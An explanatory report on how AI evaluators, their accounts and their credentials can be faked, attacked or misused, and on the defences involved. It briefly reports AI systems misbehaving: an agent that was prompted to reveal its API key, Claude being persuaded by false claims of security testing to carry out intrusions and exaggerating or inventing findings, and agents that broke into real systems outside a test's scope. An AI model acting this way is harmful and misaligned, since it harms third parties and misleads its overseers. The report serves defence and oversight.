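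Evaluators publish many of their AI reports, so anyone can compare them, but there are far fewer to compare. METR lists only 15, and a new evaluator might have just one. Honest evaluators also reuse text because they run the same tests on many models, so identical descriptions of a test would mean little. It would be much more suspicious if reports gave different models identical scores or described the same odd failure in each.

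DeepDelver found a template with a missing word in it, but a sham evaluator in 2026 could easily evade a search for copied text by having a language model write every report from scratch.

It is harder to fool someone who reruns part of the evaluation. Suppose a report claims that a downloadable model scores 80% on a public test, when its true score is 60%. A skeptic who runs 50 randomly chosen questions should see about 30 correct answers, give or take three or four, not the 40 implied by the report. That would usually expose the false score, and for many tests it would cost little. It wouldn't work for private tests, or for models whose developers restrict access.

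Rerunning a test also checks only the reported score, not whether the evaluator ran the test. A lazy evaluator could copy the results from the developer's system card, change each by a point or so, and pass. To catch this, someone has to see records that are difficult to invent, such as the model's full answers to every question, with timestamps and computing bills. Attested test runs, in which hardware signs a statement of which program it ran, could provide stronger evidence.

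An implausibly high number of reports can also suggest that a verifier isn't doing real audits. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory company IANS, recommends asking how many clients an audit firm handles each year. The same question works for an AI evaluator. A team of three that publishes a detailed safety assessment every day is probably not reading many of the model's answers.

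### Who checks the checkers

Few customers can investigate an auditor as DeepDelver did, but they can rely on accreditation, in which an outside body examines a verifier's methods, competence and independence and publishes the names of those that pass. The International Fact-Checking Network does this for fact-checkers. Each year an outside assessor reviews a fact-checker's work and its disclosures about funding and methods.

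American accountants have a peer review program, in which an independent reviewer examines a sample of a firm's work. The AICPA oversees the program and approves the bodies that administer it. A reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 file could easily miss the use of a template, since one report may look fine on its own. The AICPA alerted reviewers to this problem in May 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see unreasonable timetables or other warning signs may choose several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This is the same comparison O'Brien made, but peer reviewers have a right to see the files. For some reviews, an expert then checks the reviewer's work.

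Outside inspection can find bad work without stopping it. Oliver, a CPA, cites BF Borgers, an audit firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged with fabricating audit documentation in more than 1,500 filings. The regulator that inspects auditors of public companies had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits it examined, but for years the firm faced only minimal consequences. An accreditor has to be willing to remove a firm, and the people who rely on the accreditation have to notice when it does.

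No comparable scheme appears to exist for organizations that test the most capable AI models. Certification bodies issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI, and accreditors can assess those bodies. But the certificates cover a company's procedures, not what a particular model can do. ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, covers staff competence, test methods and record-keeping, and an accreditor could adapt it for AI evaluators.

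The accreditor's staff would need to see private test questions and the raw records of test runs, and evaluators would worry about leaks. Staff would also need to understand the tests well enough to spot a model cheating, and most people who can do that already work for an evaluator or an AI company. Peer review among evaluators would be quicker to set up. METR and Irregular could each inspect five of the other's evaluations, for example, although both would then have some reason to be lenient.

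## Keeping attackers out of auditors' accounts

Even an honest evaluator can lose control of its accounts. An attacker who gets in may be able to access unreleased AI models and confidential drafts, and publish under the evaluator's trusted name. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks from earlier that year and explained its own mistakes in some detail.

### The attacks on METR

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlling them through a web dashboard that was supposed to admit only people with the right Google login. An AI model had written the dashboard's code, and a bug in it switched off the login check without any warning, so anyone on the internet could use the dashboard for several days.

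METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching public lists of security certificates for new websites whose names suggested AI agents. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, a secret string that lets a program use an AI company's models. The attacker also added their own login to the server so they could come back.

Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of usage. METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations normally use models heavily, and staff were used to seeing strange error messages about usage limits. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The AI company had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and had no way to cap spending on the key.

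Once staff realized the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the server, replaced every key stored there and told the AI company. METR has since clarified its rules on putting its keys on personal machines. Researchers now need a security review before they put an app online, and METR has added spending alerts where it can.

In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money, and METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models. They tried to trick staff into giving away their logins or opening malware (phishing), and they tried to log in with passwords stolen from other sites (credential stuffing). They used AI agents for much of their search for weaknesses, and scanned METR's new services as they went online.

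Meanwhile, a bug in METR's public website for reading transcripts of model tests could have let outsiders read unpublished results through the site's database query feature. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but somebody had accidentally put data from restricted models in it. METR took the query feature offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher later found the bug and collected a bounty. The hackers had tried the feature in passing, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

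METR already had a SOC 2 Type I report and had published a long list of its security measures in February. Few of those measures could have helped in March, because the stolen key was on a machine that METR didn't manage.

### Earlier attacks on investigators

Hackers tried to get into verifiers' accounts long before AI evaluators existed. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board was investigating the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had brought down over Ukraine. On September 28, two weeks before the board published its final report, a hacking group set up a copy of the board's file-transfer server. According to CIO's *Russian cyberspies targeted the MH17 crash investigation*, the group set up a fake webmail server the next day to target one of the board's partners. On October 14, the day after publication, it added a copy of the board's VPN server, which gave staff remote access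 to the internal network.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company Trend Micro found these servers and thought they were very likely meant to collect staff passwords. According to NL Times' *Pro-Russia hackers targeted Dutch MH17 investigators* (2015), a spokesperson for the board confirmed the attacks to the Dutch site NU but said the board had caught them in time and none had succeeded.

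The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was less fortunate after it released a report on Russia's state doping program in July 2016. Attackers soon registered two imitations of its domain, "wada-ama", and used them for phishing, according to SecurityWeek. The imitations were "wada-awa" and "wada-arna", and in many fonts "rn" looks almost exactly like "m". WADA (2016) said that in early August someone also stole the password of Yuliya Stepanova, a key whistleblower on Russian doping, and opened her account in its athlete database.

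Between August 25 and September 12, an intruder repeatedly entered a part of the database that WADA had set up for the Rio Olympics. A group calling itself Fancy Bear then published athletes' permissions to use restricted medicines. WADA initially thought phishing had probably exposed the password, according to a statement that appears in Infobae's *Cyber Security Update* (2021). Two years later, American prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* that phishing hadn't given the attackers what they needed. They said Russian military intelligence officers therefore flew to Rio, targeted Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used, and captured an Olympic official's login. An indictment is only an accusation, but the prosecutors had had two more years to investigate.

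WADA also found that some of the published PDFs did not match its records, and the prosecutors say the attackers altered some documents. The attackers contacted about 186 reporters to promote the leak. WADA had confirmed that the attackers had its data, so a journalist had good reason to assume that any document in the leak was genuine, including the altered ones. WADA couldn't easily correct the record, because the true versions were private medical files.

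In 2018 attackers used the name of Spiez Laboratory to target experts invited to its conference. The Swiss laboratory had analyzed the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Local (2018) reported that someone posing as the organizers of its upcoming chemical weapons conference had sent the invited experts a Word document of instructions. According to Kaspersky's *Hades, the actor behind Olympic Destroyer is still alive*, a document about the conference contained a hidden program that downloaded remote-control software if the reader allowed it to run. The laboratory warned the experts that the file was not its own, and it detected no loss of data.

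The Local identified the hackers as the Russian group Sandworm. Kaspersky was more careful, because the hackers it suspected had previously planted false clues pointing to North Korea. But Russian intelligence seems to have been interested in the laboratory. The American indictment also alleges that four Russian officers planned to travel to Spiez in April 2018, before Dutch intelligence interrupted them at an earlier stop in The Hague.

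Bellingcat, whose name appears on many fake videos, has also had its accounts attacked. Between February 2015 and July 2016, hackers sent three of its researchers fake Gmail security notices. The attempts failed, according to Security Affairs' *Russian hackers spy on Citizen Journalists investigating on Flight MH17 Crash*. In 2019, a more elaborate campaign targeted more than 30 people who worked on Russia, including Bellingcat staff, through the encrypted email service ProtonMail.

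Bellingcat's *Guccifer Rising?* (2019) reconstructs one password theft using the victim's browser and login records. The victim clicked a link in a fake security alert, landed on a copy of ProtonMail's site and typed in a password. The fake site then redirected the victim to the real inbox so that nothing would seem wrong. The victim became suspicious and changed the password about five minutes after entering it. More than an hour later, a series of logins failed. ProtonMail believes these were the attackers trying the old password.

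Those few minutes were still useful to the attackers. About 40 minutes after the break-in, one of the victim's contacts received a phishing email. Another went to a journalist who had never exchanged ProtonMail messages with the victim, but whose address appeared in an email a colleague had forwarded. One careless login can therefore expose the other people working on an investigation, even if the attackers never read a draft.

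### A congressman's name as bait

An attacker can also impersonate an investigator without breaking into the investigator's accounts. John Moolenaar chairs the US House committee that investigates strategic competition with China. In July 2025, shortly before American and Chinese officials met for trade talks in Sweden, several trade groups, law firms and government agencies received emails in his name. The sender asked for their views on draft legislation and wrote, "Your insights are essential," according to The Hacker News (2025). Opening the attached draft installed spyware.

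The request was plausible because congressional committees consult outside experts, and few lobbyists would want to ignore a committee. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* reported that the emails came from a nongovernmental address. Particle.news' *Proofpoint* identifies an account at Zoho, a webmail provider. The address began with "uschina", which looks official if the reader doesn't check the rest.

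The security company Proofpoint saw similar emails through August. According to its report *Going Underground*, the group also posed as the US-China Business Council. Proofpoint considers the group China-aligned, and the committee blamed the Chinese state. In a letter, the committee's senior Democrat relied on news reports to name a specific group, APT41 (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). China's embassy said it opposes all cyberattacks and objected to accusations without solid evidence.

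In January 2025, four of the committee's own staff received phishing emails while working on a confidential investigation of ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned crane maker, Moolenaar told Jones (2025). The sender claimed to be ZPMC's representative in North America, and links in the emails led to a page meant to steal the staff's Microsoft 365 logins. An attacker could target an AI evaluator's staff in the same way by posing as the developer whose model they are testing.

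Criminals also send such emails in bulk. Over three days in April 2026, people at more than 2,000 organizations received emails that appeared to come from Anthropic and accused them of breaking the rules for using Claude. Microsoft traced the links through several pages and concluded that they probably led to a fake Microsoft login page. An evaluator that uses Claude every day might take such a warning seriously.

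### How a passkey rejects a lookalike site

Many organizations protect logins with a password and a six-digit code from a phone. According to ProtonMail, the 2019 attackers' fake site logged in to the real one as the victim typed, so it could pass on the code before it expired. A code works for anyone who enters it in time, and someone who mistakes a fake site for the real one will enter the code as well as the password.

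A passkey removes that choice from the user. It is a pair of keys, like those used for digital signatures, that a phone, computer or small hardware device creates for one website. The device keeps the private key and records the site's domain with it. The site receives only the public key. Logging in then works as follows:

1. The site sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks that the page's real address belongs to the domain for which it is requesting a passkey.
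3. The device finds the passkey for that domain and asks the user for a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the site's identity, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

Apart from some technical fields, the signed message is *H*(domain) followed by *H*(challenge, page address), where *H* is the hash function SHA-256. The browser fills in the page address, so the page can't falsify it.

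Suppose a Bellingcat researcher with a ProtonMail passkey lands on the fake site "mailprotonmail" and doesn't notice the misspelling. The account is still protected, because the device has no passkey for that domain and so signs nothing. The fake site could fetch a genuine challenge from ProtonMail and request the ProtonMail passkey, but the browser would refuse because the page is on a different domain. Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the signed data would include the fake site's address, so ProtonMail would reject it.

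Passkeys would therefore have stopped the 2019 thefts, if ProtonMail had supported them and had not accepted a password instead. They would also have protected the Dutch webmail and VPN logins, the committee staff's Microsoft accounts, and the accounts at risk in the Claude campaign. At WADA, a password captured over Wi-Fi would have been useless without the official's device. But in all these cases, if the real site still accepts passwords, an attacker can use a fake one to tell the user that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password.

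METR closed that gap before the May campaign. It says that by February its central login system accepted only FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, and most services also required a METR-approved device. The FIDO2 requirement would also have defeated credential stuffing against the central system, because it didn't accept passwords. METR doesn't credit any single measure with stopping the phishing, though.

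A passkey can't protect someone who opens malware. The Spiez document and the Moolenaar attachment attacked the reader's computer directly, and an attacker who controls a computer may be able to use accounts that are already open on it. Passkeys wouldn't have protected METR's $600,000 in credits either, because an API key works for whoever holds it and the dashboard had stopped checking logins.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC can stop

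Email was designed without any check on who sent a message. Each message carries two sender addresses. Mail servers return undeliverable messages to one, called the envelope address. The reader normally sees only the other, the "From" address, and a forger can write anything there.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sender's domain on a message's envelope. A verifier publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain, and the recipient's mail server checks whether the message came from one of them. SPF alone does little against forgery, because an attacker can put their own domain on the envelope, pass the check, and still write the verifier's address in the "From" line.

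With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs a hash of the message's text and some of its headers. The recipient's server checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published, which reveals whether anyone changed the signed parts on the way. But an attacker can sign with their own domain's key, so a valid DKIM signature doesn't mean the message came from the sender shown.

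Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), a message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, which the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for how other mail servers should handle failures: deliver them, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. The owner can also ask for reports of failures, which may give a verifier its first warning that someone is forging its address.

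DMARC could have caught most of the 2019 ProtonMail phishing emails. These showed ProtonMail's real support address as the sender, but the envelope address belonged to an account at a free German webmail service. SPF could have passed for the webmail service's domain, but that domain didn't match ProtonMail's, so a DMARC policy of rejection should have blocked the emails if the receiving server followed it. At least one earlier phishing email was sent from an account on ProtonMail itself, through ProtonMail's own servers, so it could pass every check.

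The emails in Moolenaar's name would pass these checks too if the attackers opened a Zoho account and sent mail through it, because Zoho's servers were allowed to send that mail and the visible address matched. None of the checks verifies that the account holder is a congressman. The sender also chooses the display name, such as "Anthropic Teams" in the Claude campaign.

Email from a lookalike domain can also pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. Whoever registered "wada-arna" controlled the domain and could have set up all three correctly. An evaluator can register a few obvious misspellings of its own name before an attacker does, but it can't buy them all. DMARC could have blocked the Spiez emails if they forged the laboratory's own domain, but not if they came from a similar one. The press reports mention only a "fake email address", so it isn't clear which happened.

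An evaluator should still set its DMARC policy to "reject". Otherwise an attacker can send email from the evaluator's exact address, and even a careful recipient may see nothing wrong. The policy forces the attacker to use a different address, which the recipient has a chance to notice.

### Separating sensitive data

Some attacks will succeed, so verifiers also need to limit how much any one account can reach. METR sorts its data into four broad categories by sensitivity. Published results are the least sensitive, followed by unpublished work on public models. The third category covers the outputs of private models, and keys for models that are private or have their safeguards off. The most sensitive category covers AI companies' secrets, such as training methods and release dates.

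The researcher whose server leaked the key in March had no access to the two most sensitive categories, so the attacker got a great deal of free computing but couldn't reach company secrets or restricted models such as Mythos Preview. This limit on access was the clearest success among METR's defenses, and it didn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

METR keeps its projects separate, too. When a company gives it early access to a model, staff call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs. They keep the evaluation's code in a private copy that other colleagues can't open. An attacker who took over the chat account of an employee outside the evaluation might learn that METR was testing something called playful-panda, but not who made it. METR also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on the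 displays outside meeting rooms.

The May database shows how separation can fail. METR had a rule about which data belonged there, and someone broke it by accident. Since then METR has run its public websites on systems separate from its internal ones, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. Somebody could still expose a sensitive file by copying it to the public side.

WADA also benefited from keeping parts of its database separate. The stolen login gave access to the area for the Rio Olympics, and investigators found no sign that the intruder had reached the rest of the database. The separation did not protect the Olympic athletes whose medical records were in that area. Prosecutors say the attackers published private or medical information on about 250 athletes, including data stolen from other organizations.

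Separation slows research, because people can't see each other's results or reuse each other's data without permission. METR therefore keeps the strictest rules for its most sensitive work and lets researchers handle public-model data more freely. That is reasonable, but someone has to classify each new dataset correctly.

### Short-lived credentials

A stolen key is less useful to an attacker if it soon stops working. In May 2026 the makers of LiteLLM, the AI tool through which attackers had reached Mercor, accidentally published a file containing a master key. They noticed and deleted the file but never cancelled the key. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker used the key in October to take control of the project's code and release a version containing malware. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times.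 Within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

If the key had expired after a day, it would have been useless to the attacker in October. METR has shortened the life of its own credentials since its incidents. But a shorter life might not have helped much in March, because the attacker had a login to the server and could have collected any new key it received. Expiry works best against someone who has copied a key but can't get back to where it came from.

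A spending limit would have worked better in that case. The losses ran at $29,000 a day, so a daily limit of $5,000 would have cut them by more than 80%, and it might have alerted METR on the first day. But genuine evaluations can also be expensive. An evaluator could give each planned test its own key and budget, and cancel both when the test ends. Heavy use of a key with no test scheduled would then be easy to spot, even at an organization where heavy use is normal.

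### Confirming a request another way

Checking with the supposed sender is the simplest defense against the emails in Moolenaar's name. A lobbyist who called the committee's office, using the number on its official website, could have learned that he had sent no such draft. Calling the supposed sender would also have exposed the Spiez document, and it would help an AI company that unexpectedly received "draft findings" from an evaluator.

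The recipient has to choose the channel used to verify a message. During the WADA breach, users of its database received emails in the name of its deputy director general, Rob Koehler, saying that WADA's president wanted to speak with them about the attacks. WADA said Koehler had sent no such email. Someone who replied might have ended up on the phone with the attacker, and the call would have seemed to confirm the email. Replying to the email, calling a number in its signature or accepting an incoming call proves very little about who sent it. A message from a colleague's real account also proves little if an attacker may have taken over the account.

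Phoning about every attachment would be impractical, so organizations need to decide which requests to check by phone. Good candidates are unexpected files, changes to who can access a model, and requests for passwords or keys. For regular work, an evaluator and an AI company can agree to exchange drafts through one shared system, so that any draft sent by email would look suspicious, however convincing it was.

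Calling a known number to check a message doesn't work so well with strangers. In 2024 a Chinese-speaking hacking group wrote to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organization, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. The sender used a free email account, claimed to be a user having trouble with an AI tool, and attached a file with more details. The recipients had no known number for the sender, and AI organizations want to hear from users who find problems. Staff can open such files on an isolated computer that holds no keys or private data.

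METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers. That would block many kinds of malware, but attackers often use software that organizations already trust. The Spiez document ran commands through PowerShell, which comes with Windows, and the emails in Moolenaar's name led to the installation of a Microsoft programming tool that allows remote access. Blocking both programs for everyone would be hard, because an evaluator's programmers may well need them.

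## Confirming that someone who claims to be a tester is one

An AI company also has to decide who gets a tester's access. A stranger might claim to work for AISI, or for a security firm with permission to attack a client's systems. If the company believes a false claim, the stranger gets a working login without having to steal one.

### Why people claim to be testers

Testers can use models that the public can't. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it built for security work, to CAISI and AISI for evaluation, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to give the model's full hacking abilities only to a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

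Testers also often get models with the safeguards off, because an evaluator learns little about a model's abilities from its refusals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes AISI testing Claude without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of a set of requests for advanced hacking help, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can reach, completed 95%.

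People who believe someone is a tester also give them the benefit of the doubt. Security testing looks much like an attack, so a supposed tester has an innocent explanation for almost anything suspicious in the logs.

### False testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It banned the accounts as it found them.

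*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects objections from independent security researchers and others. Anthropic named no victims and didn't explain how it had linked the attackers to China. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Few of the attacks worked, and the attackers relied on common tools that defenders already knew. Researchers also doubted that AI agents could carry out long attacks without human input. Anthropic said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as logins that didn't work.

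Later events have weakened the doubt about what agents can do. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task. The complaints about missing evidence are more serious, but they mostly concern who the attackers were and how much Claude achieved. Anthropic presumably had the operators' messages, so it could know that they had claimed to be testers even if it was wrong about their nationality.

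Attackers have also posed as testers to spread malware. In May 2023 someone invented a security firm, High Sierra Cyber Security, and a staff of researchers. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Create Synthetic Security Researchers to Steal IP* (2023), the fake researchers used social media to advertise code that supposedly exploited flaws in Signal, WhatsApp and other software. Anyone who ran it got malware. The security company VulnCheck, which uncovered the scheme, thought the attackers might be trying to steal real researchers' unpublished exploits. Each time VulnCheck reported a page to GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted it, GitHub removed the page and the attackers made another. North Korean hackers had tried something similar in 2021 with a fake research blog.

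These attackers wanted victims to run a file, but a website, a staff and a list of published work would also look good in an application for access to a restricted AI model.

### Real access in the wrong hands

In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that member's credentials and worked out where to find the model using details from the Mercor data breach. It then used the model regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

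The person in this account used their real identity and did work for the contractor, which a passport check and a call to the employer would have confirmed. They misused real access. Vetting can make such misuse rarer but can't rule it out.

Misuse also becomes more likely as more people get access. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86%.

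### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered approved users three levels of reduced cyber safeguards. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.)

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
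| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks and building the tools for them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company called Persona runs the check, and photocopies, student IDs and employee badges are not acceptable.

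For Red Team Access, a testing firm also has to show that it does this kind of work, for example with an accreditation from a recognized body or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. High Sierra would have struggled to meet this requirement because its creators had made its profiles themselves.

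Other evidence is easier to fake. Applicants vouch for their own security controls, such as background checks on staff. A company's in-house red team can include a SOC 2 Type II report in its evidence, but a sham auditor could supply that report.

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes some of the blocks on general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for hacking. Individuals go through an ID check, also run by Persona, and since September 1 they have had to log in with a hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* points out that the ID check connects a real person to the account, while the key protects the account afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, support staff can't recover these accounts, so an impostor can't talk them into resetting a login.

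OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. Riley reported that, by default, these customers' programs can reach the model only from approved networks. A thief with a stolen API key would therefore usually also need access to the customer's network.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Approved organizations must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorized access. Anthropic has been slower to open up biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company said Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and promised professional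 biologists a vetted route to access.

Neither company appears to publish a full procedure for giving access to AISI, CAISI or METR, and both companies probably arrange it directly. Anthropic's application does have a category for government red teams, which must name their leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test. These requirements suit a team testing its own government's computers better than an institute evaluating Claude. A company that regularly works with AISI knows whom to call there to confirm who a tester is, but its staff may also be less careful with a stranger who mentions a familiar colleague.

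### A sound procedure

Suppose a woman who calls herself Dr. Rao writes to an AI company. She says she works for AISI and asks for an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The company could take these steps:

1. Check her passport against a live selfie. A match is good evidence that she is Rao, but a passport doesn't name her employer.
2. Ask AISI whether Rao works there, whether she is on this evaluation and whether she may request access. Staff should call a contact they already have.
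3. Give her a login that works only with her own hardware key on a device that AISI manages.
4. Agree on a written scope: which model she may use, which safeguards will be off, what she will test and roughly how much computing she will need.
5. Log her use and compare it with the scope.
6. End her access on a fixed date, or earlier if AISI reports that she has left the project.

The contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview case would have passed the first two steps. A login tied to one device would have made sharing harder, though someone could still lend out the unlocked device. The written scope might have helped most, because someone comparing the logs with the contractor's assigned tests could have noticed that this use wasn't part of any test. A filter for dangerous requests would miss people who deliberately avoid making them.

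Logging creates a problem for evaluators with private tests. If CAISI's prompts are in a developer's logs, the developer could learn the questions and train the next model on them. Anthropic's program requires the company to retain users' data by default, although some organizations are exempt. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the full logs while the developer sees only who used the model, when, from which device and how much. The developer would then miss some misuse, so it should be able to demand the full logs if something looks wrong.

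Fixed end dates force a company to repeat its checks. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, organizations that already had Mythos through Project Glasswing, its earlier limited release, didn't need reapproval for the models they were using. This exemption spares them paperwork but carries over any mistake made in the first review.

### Why a model can't check a claim made in text

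An impostor can type "I work for AISI" as easily as an employee can. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack, and ten of them are real testers. All ten say they are testers, and so does one in ten of the other 990. The model receives 109 claims, and only 9% are true. If the claim reliably got people help, more people would lie and the percentage would fall.

A real employee's name or an official letterhead does little to confirm that someone is a tester, because an impostor can copy either. Even a valid digital signature would show that AISI signed the letter, but not that the person pasting it into the chat is the person it names.

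Real testers can also give a model false information by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and Claude broke into real companies' systems. So a model has reason to be cautious even when the person telling it "this is only a test" is honest.

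The company therefore has to check the claim outside the conversation and attach the result to the account. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by changing the safeguards for approved accounts, so claiming to be a tester does not give an unapproved user the same access.

The model can still limit the damage by attacking only the targets a researcher has authorized, as OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do. Riley reports that in a test with tempting targets nearby, it went outside the authorized scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. But a model that stays within the stated scope will attack the wrong system if the user falsely claims to own it.

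### Researchers whom vetting shuts out

Strict vetting also keeps out honest people. Before OpenAI introduced Daybreak's tiers, leading models often refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security researcher describes running into Claude's new safeguards after asking about configuration options in Git, a common programming tool.

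Approval can be quick for someone with a public record. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its writer was blocked one morning and had approval within three hours. The writer suspected that approval depended on public work tied to a specific organization, which a newcomer may not have.

A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two certified testers, so a consultant working alone can't qualify that way. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. In biology, OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

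Verification mistakes are also hard to fix. OpenAI has told Daybreak applicants that they can't retry or appeal a failed verification, and that support staff can't explain the result. It also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process, and warned that reapplying might not restore their access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

These rules may be harder for honest newcomers to meet than for the best-funded impostors. A government can issue a real passport in a false name, register a company and wait a year. It would have more trouble getting AISI to vouch for a stranger, or hiding months of misuse from someone who reads the logs.

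Vetting also lets AI companies choose who tests their restricted models, and a company might prefer not to admit its critics. Independent researchers can still test downloadable models without permission, as METR did with Chinese ones.

Companies could let a university or an established evaluator vouch for an independent researcher, whose access would at first be narrow in scope and short. They could also give reasons for a refusal and let a person review it. Strict checks are probably justified for models with their safeguards off, because one wrong approval could do a lot of harm. They are harder to justify for basic defensive work, where a wrong approval helps an attacker less and a wrong refusal may leave a flaw unfixed.

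## How AI evaluation reports, model cards and institute findings can be forged

An attacker who can't get a tester's login can still copy what testers and developers publish. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By May 7 a fake version that delivered malware had become the top trending project on Hugging Face.

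### The fake OpenAI model card

Attackers posted a fake version of OpenAI's Hugging Face model "openai/privacy-filter" at "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The security company HiddenLayer found the fake and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied the model card almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's real PDF, so a cautious reader who followed the link would have found a genuine document that agreed with the card.

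Only the instructions differed, telling users to download the whole project and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like a model loading, then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for tampering. That function fetched the malware. On Windows it stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Macs and Linux machines it failed without showing an error.

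The fake collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer examined the accounts behind the likes and found that 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, while another 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. Those 657 accounts were likely bots, and only the other ten might have been real people. HiddenLayer concluded that the download and like counts were both almost certainly inflated.

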